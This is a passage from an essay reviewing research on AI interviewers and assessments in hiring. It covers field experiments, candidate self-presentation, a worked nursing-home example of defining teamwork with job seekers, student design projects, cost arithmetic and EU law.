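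The agent introduced itself as an AI and followed the same guide as the recruiters, which covered up to 14 topics and allowed follow-up questions. Applicants then took a test of language and analytical skills. In all three groups, human recruiters reviewed the interviews and test results and made the hiring decisions, and the applicants knew this.

| Share of all applications in the group | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
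|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

These differences are unlikely to be due to chance. They also went against the expectations of the firm's own recruiters, 61% of whom thought the AI's interviews would be of lower quality. In the revised *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), Jabarian and Henkel add that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive, and that the interviews were more consistent while still responding to individual applicants. (After the experiment, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG.)

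Applicants mostly didn't mind being interviewed by the AI. In a survey that 14% of those invited completed, they rated the two kinds of interview about equally fair and comfortable, though they found the AI less natural. Fewer reported gender discrimination with the AI (3.3% against 6.0%). Among applicants who made a choice, 78% picked the AI, perhaps partly because it could interview them straight away. But 5% of the AI's interviews ended because the applicant refused to talk to it, and another 7% had technical failures.

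In the experiment, the AI asked the questions and people did the judging, so it didn't test an AI hiring assessment. This addresses Paul's complaint that Michelle may never hear his story, at least for applicants who finish both the interview and the test. Follow-up questions also let him notice and correct some misunderstandings. But the recruiter who listens afterwards can misunderstand him in new ways, when he isn't there to object. Applicants with a human interviewer spoke directly to the person who would decide.

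Recruiters also relied less on the interview, and more on the language test, when the AI had conducted the interview. Among applicants who came to a recruitment site in person, an interview score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 10-percentage-point higher chance of an offer if the recruiter had conducted the interview, but only about 7 points if the AI had. Applicants interviewed by the AI got more offers overall, but what they said in the interview seems to have mattered less.

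They also asked fewer questions. Jabarian and Henkel see this as a sign of more useful interviews, since recruiters made fewer offers to applicants who asked a lot of questions. Aizenberg and colleagues would probably see it differently, because asking is one of the main ways a candidate finds out what an employer means. (Some of the missing questions may only have been about shifts or pay.)

The 78% preference for the AI may not settle the whole argument. Williams points out that people in degrading situations sometimes come to see themselves as others see them, so their contentment doesn't prove that they are respected. But he had extreme exploitation in mind, and a short phone interview is nothing like that. Anyone who wants employers to see the world from the job seeker's point of view should also take job seekers' preference for the AI seriously.

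Preferences about who conducts an interview differ from views about who should make the decision. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) surveyed 1,919 people about hiring procedures that gave AI different amounts of authority. Participants who thought an employer had less right to decide in a given way were more inclined to withdraw their application (the two ratings had a correlation of -0.46). PSG's applicants knew that a person would decide, so their choices aren't evidence of how they would have felt about an AI score.

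Applicants may have no chance to explain why they chose an AI or a human interviewer. Those who chose the AI did slightly worse on both tests, averaging 3.14 out of 6 for language against 3.37 for those who chose a human. An employer who knows this can treat choosing the AI as a sign of weakness. Someone who picked it only because it was available that evening would look the same to the employer as someone who was afraid of a human interviewer. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi in which this inference leaves weaker applicants worse off than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random.

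### Guessing what the software wants

Candidates who can't see how software interprets them have to guess, and their guess affects how they present themselves. For *AI assessment changes human behavior* (2025), Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse ran 12 studies with 13,342 participants, most of them recruited online. People who expected an AI assessor presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than people who expected a human.

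In a study by Goergen and colleagues, participants described how they approach tasks. Those told nothing about an assessor averaged 5.42 on a seven-point scale of analytical thinking, compared with 5.60 for those who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for those who expected an AI. People adjusted their self-descriptions for both assessors, but more than twice as much for the AI. The researchers then considered a hypothetical employer who wanted candidates scoring above, for example, 6. With that cut-off, 27% of participants would get the job under AI assessment but not under human assessment. Other cut-offs gave similar patterns.

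The shift seems to come from a belief about AI. In another study, Goergen and colleagues asked some participants to write why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuitions. These participants then presented themselves as slightly *less* analytical than people who expected a human to assess them.

Aizenberg and colleagues place the harm mainly after Paul submits his recording, but these results suggest that it can start earlier. If Paul thinks software rewards logic, he may cut the part of his story about looking after exhausted colleagues, and Michelle won't find it even if she watches the whole video. Candidates have always tailored their stories to interviewers, and they are free to, so this isn't simply a loss of autonomy. But Paul would be tailoring his story to a belief that may be false, with no listener whose reaction could correct it.

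Telling candidates that a human will make the final decision reduces the effect without removing it. Goergen and colleagues had participants rank eight of their own attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, and added up the positions of the analytical ones. The total could run from 10 (all four at the top) to 26 (all four at the bottom). The median was 18 for participants who expected an AI, 20 for those who expected a human, and 19 for those who expected an AI to assess the early stages and a human to make the final decision.

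Telling candidates how the software works is one possible remedy, and Goergen and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act encourages this kind of disclosure. They also warn that it could change how candidates adjust their behaviour, since a candidate who knows exactly what earns a high teamwork score has a strong incentive to tell a story that earns one.

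## Designing an assessment with job seekers

Telling candidates how a teamwork score works is of limited use if the employer never settled what teamwork means in the job. Aizenberg and colleagues want employers to start there, before anyone has decided that an algorithm should do the assessing. They propose four questions about the choice of assessment paradigm, meaning a set of assumptions about what an attribute is and how people can come to know it:

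1. Which meanings of an attribute can this paradigm discover, and which does it miss?
2. Which other paradigms could the employer use?
3. What are the ethical implications of each choice?
4. Which means of assessment fit the preferred paradigm?

An employer who begins with a vendor's catalogue starts at the last question and answers the others by default.

Aizenberg and colleagues mostly have in mind an interpretive alternative to the psychometric paradigm. An assessor tries to find out what a person did, how and why, and to see it from that person's point of view. Aizenberg and colleagues don't apply all four questions to any one attribute, so an invented case may help.

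### Teamwork on a night shift

A nursing home is hiring care assistants for its night shift, when two assistants look after each floor. The advert asks for "teamwork", and the home starts by asking people what they mean by it. Aizenberg and colleagues want job seekers to help answer this, along with managers, recruiters and the people who will build the assessment. They also want participants to give concrete examples and stories, since a group can easily agree that teamwork matters without agreeing on what it is.

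The manager says that good teamwork means leaving nothing unfinished for the day staff. The night assistants say it means stopping their own work when a colleague needs help lifting a resident. These two views conflict at half past six in the morning, when an assistant who goes to help will leave her notes half written. A job seeker who has worked in another home gives a different example of teamwork, telling a nurse that she seems to be giving the wrong medicine. Everyone agrees, though, that the day staff need accurate notes about the night.

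The home then asks whether each meaning fits the psychometric paradigm. Writing accurate notes comes fairly close. The home could show every candidate the same recorded night, containing twelve events the day staff would need to know about, and count how many appear in the candidate's notes. Candidates would do better on some recordings than others, so the home would need several. Still, Aizenberg and colleagues say an employer can consider psychometric measurement for this kind of attribute, and software could do the counting. The home should label the result "handover notes" rather than "teamwork".

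Deciding when to abandon your own work to help someone doesn't fit, because the right answer depends on how urgent the work is and what the home expects of its staff. A candidate from a home with four assistants per floor may have good reasons for an answer that sounds selfish. So the home needs a way for both sides to work out what the answer meant, such as a talk with the night supervisor. She could ask every candidate about a time when two people needed them at once, say what she took from the story, and let the candidate correct her before she rates it. Asking everyone the same first question would keep some of the structure that helps interviews predict performance. The conversation should also cover speaking up to a nurse.

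The notes test gives candidates no say in what counts, but talking can also be unfair, since someone with a strong accent may do better on the test than with a prejudiced supervisor.

Aizenberg and colleagues want technology to support the exchange between people instead of replacing it. They don't insist on a face-to-face meeting or on keeping AI out. The home could use software to book the call, send candidates a description of the half-past-six problem the day before, and draft a summary that the candidate and supervisor both edit.

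One weakness of the procedure is that the job seekers who help define teamwork in March are not the ones who apply in November. Later applicants can't change the definition of anything the home measures, just as they couldn't change a vendor's. Consulting job seekers should make that definition better informed, but only the conversation gives each applicant a say. Aizenberg and colleagues also don't explain who decides if the manager and the assistants still disagree after discussing it.

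### Two student projects

Two master's students at Delft tried parts of this approach before the 2023 paper appeared. Aizenberg advised one and discussed the work with the other, and the same entrepreneur was the company mentor for both, so neither project is an independent test.

Ter Haar Romenij (2020), in *Empowering Academic Graduate Job Search*, designed a platform that matches graduates with vacancies by task, without relying on job titles or diplomas. Graduates sort tasks from their degree, such as "conduct market research", into desired, OK and undesired. Employers describe each vacancy with up to ten tasks from a shared list. The platform then ranks the vacancies by how well they match the graduate's preferences. Vacancies with undesired tasks stay visible, and the platform tells users this. An early version also let graduates show how good they were at each task. Ter Haar Romenij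 dropped this feature after interviews with employers, because it introduced a value judgement and made the platform less about what graduates wanted to do. The platform therefore represents graduates without scoring them, though employers still decide whom to hire.

In a test with 11 job seekers, several wanted a level between tasks they would and would not like to do, so "OK" was added. Five recent design graduates then tried a paper version. All five found it a valuable way to look for work, but two felt only partly represented because they couldn't say which topics they cared about, such as sustainability. Ter Haar Romenij decided not to add topics for now, since searching by topic might lead graduates back to the jobs they already knew about. That may be sensible, but it meant overruling participants on self-representation, the value the project was supposed to protect.

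He did let users explain their desired tasks in their own words, as three of the five had asked. One of them pointed out that someone else might like the same task "for a whole different reason". After his sessions with employers, he noted that two parties might also interpret a task differently. So even with a shared vocabulary, they would still need to discuss what they mean. He ran out of time to test the final version with users, and he hadn't established that employers, who would pay for it, would find it useful.

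Van der Ploeg (2021), in *The Meaning in Hiring*, built bad interviews on purpose. None of the people interviewed earlier in the project had ever faced AI in a job application, and frustrating them seemed a good way to find out what they valued. Seven students and recent graduates, aged 24 to 27, recorded answers for what looked like an AI interviewer, in four situations:

- The system asked a single question and said that the answer was enough to decide whether they got the job.
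- It announced that it would alter their face and voice to limit recruiters' bias.
- It asked questions that needed long answers and allowed 20 seconds for them (later 60).
- It pretended not to have received an answer, and kept asking for it again until the participant gave up.

The next day, each participant received a report with an unexplained percentage score, an unflattering screenshot and garbled quotations. One participant had mentioned the organisation TNO, pronouncing the letters in Dutch, and the transcript rendered the name as "They know".

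The interviews mostly left people uneasy and confused. They missed being able to ask questions or steer the conversation, and five of the seven said it was hard to convey their meaning and values. The reports made most of them sad or angry. But many also looked for something they recognised and reasoned from that, and one woman partly saw herself in a report that van der Ploeg had designed to be nonsense. This is a problem for any remedy that relies on candidates approving their own profiles, because some will approve a wrong one.

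Van der Ploeg then tried a correction step with three design students, two of whom had done the earlier interviews. They answered ordinary interview questions, including one about handling a disagreement with a teammate, and could then edit both the transcript and a written interpretation of each answer. They valued the chance to make corrections and thought the interpretations had captured the gist. But their spoken words looked wrong to them on the page, and they struggled to say what was missing. One said that a reader would think he was crazy. The corrections also came too late to help with the next question. One participant took a question about work ethic to be about working ethically and kept answering on that basis.

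These tests led to three design requirements:

- **Feedback during the interview.** Candidates need to know how an answer came across while they can still adjust the next one.
- **Realistic expectations at every stage.** Candidates should know how an AI interview differs from one with a person, and employers should know how reliable the grading is.
- **A way to reach a person when something goes wrong.** Candidates need this during the interview or straight afterwards, since many of them never get as far as a human interviewer.

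In 2021, van der Ploeg thought meeting the feedback requirement would depend on advances in language processing. Many of those advances have since happened, and the AI interviewer in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment could ask follow-up questions. Meeting the requirements on expectations and help from a person depends more on what employers are willing to do.

Ten test sessions with young, highly educated people can help designers decide what to build, but they aren't enough to establish how common these problems are. Because a human played the AI throughout, the tests also couldn't show whether an answer loses its meaning when it is turned into a number, as van der Ploeg acknowledges. The claim that it does is central to Aizenberg and colleagues' argument.

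### Editing, re-recording and feedback

In *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little*, Sakib, Rayasam and Dey (2026) tested correction and feedback with 180 people, mostly students, from 19 American universities. All of them had done an AI interview before. They were split into six groups of 30 for a mock interview. In three of the groups, people saw a transcript of each answer and could change it. One group could re-record the answer, another could edit the text within a time limit, and the third could choose either method. Participants then rated the experience from 1 to 5.

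| Average rating | Re-record only | Edit only | Choice of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of control | 3.57 | 3.68 | 3.49 |
| Expressing themselves well | 3.21 | 3.32 | 2.97 |
| Confidence | 3.32 | 3.50 | 3.53 |
| Usefulness | 3.57 | 3.40 | 3.46 |

People liked editing because they could fix a mistake without starting again, although some rewrote whole answers because they worried about how they would come across. People who could choose between options were the most confident but felt they had expressed themselves least well, apparently because they kept second-guessing which option to use.

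The largest of these gaps is about a third of a point. Sakib and colleagues report significant differences on everything except usefulness, but their analysis may have treated several ratings from one person as ratings from separate people, which would make small differences look more certain than they are. The editing group's average for control is 3.678 to three decimals, which can't come from 30 whole-number ratings but can come from 90, so each person probably gave three.

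The other three groups couldn't change their answers, but a language model commented on each answer. People who got both encouragement and suggestions for improvement felt the most acknowledged, at 3.40, compared with 3.10 for encouragement alone and 2.70 for suggestions alone. They were also the least confident, at 2.67 against 3.30 for encouragement alone, though that gap narrowly missed significance. Some took the suggestions as criticism. The feedback during interviews that van der Ploeg recommends may therefore unsettle some job seekers.

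Every group had at least one of these features, so the experiment can't show that editing or feedback improves on an ordinary recorded interview. Participants also knew that nobody would evaluate their answers.

More importantly, a candidate might feel more in control without having any more influence over what the employer sees. No employer read the edited answers in this experiment. In a real system, a candidate could carefully repair a transcript while the software scored the original recording or the recruiter looked only at the ranking. An edit button at the nursing home would matter only if the supervisor read the edited version before deciding.

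### The cost of talking to everyone

A nursing home can probably talk to most of its applicants. Johnson and Johnson received over 1 million applications for 28,000 openings in 2017, according to figures that van der Ploeg cites. A 20-minute conversation with each applicant would take

1,000,000 × 20 minutes ≈ 333,000 hours

which is roughly 200 people interviewing full time for a year, before anyone has written up a note.

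The time needed looks less unreasonable for a single opening. Each one had about 36 applicants, so talking to all of them would take 12 hours, or less than 1% of the hours a full-time employee works in a year. That's arguably not much for a job someone may hold for a decade, though it is a lot for a Christmas job in a shop.

An employer could also hold fewer conversations by assessing measurable attributes first. Suppose the nursing home had 36 applicants and talked only to the 12 who held the right certificate and passed the notes test. The conversations would then take four hours. This seems compatible with Aizenberg and colleagues' principle as long as no contested attribute affects who gets through. The rejected applicants would not discuss their teamwork, but the employer would not have scored it either.

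Another option is to let an AI hold the conversations and have a recruiter read a summary that the candidate has corrected. At five minutes per summary, recruiters at Johnson & Johnson would need about 83,000 hours, or three hours per opening. Candidates would lose the chance to talk to the person who decides.

Aizenberg and colleagues accept that respecting autonomy over self-representation will probably require more time, effort and money from employers, even with help from technology. They still want employers to justify any limit on this autonomy, but they also call using assessments that impose a non-negotiable view of contested attributes scientifically and morally "unacceptable". If using such assessments is always unacceptable, it's unclear which limits an employer could justify. Perhaps they mean that an employer short of time may hold shorter or fewer conversations but not replace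 them with a score. They don't say how to judge when a large number of applicants justifies a limit, and they leave the wider conflict to choices about the labour market, the economy and politics.

An exemption for large employers would also affect some job seekers more than others. The two job seekers van der Ploeg interviewed at the start of the project felt they had represented themselves well in ordinary interviews, but both were graduates in a tight labour market. Van der Ploeg suggests people are most likely to lose the opportunity to represent themselves well when they apply for high-volume jobs, where the employer can easily find someone else. Those applicants are also the least able to insist on a conversation.

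### What EU law requires

Two European Union laws, the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation, cover parts of this procedure, but neither requires employers to ask job seekers what an attribute means. Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI that infers emotions from faces, voices or other biometric data in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons, and the European Commission's guidelines apply the ban to recruitment too. The Act also classes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Employers who use such software will have to assign trained people to oversee it, tell candidates they are using it, and explain its role in a decision to those who ask. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so employers should check the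 date in the current text. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, which already applies, candidates can generally ask for human review of a significant decision made entirely by software, give their point of view and contest the result.
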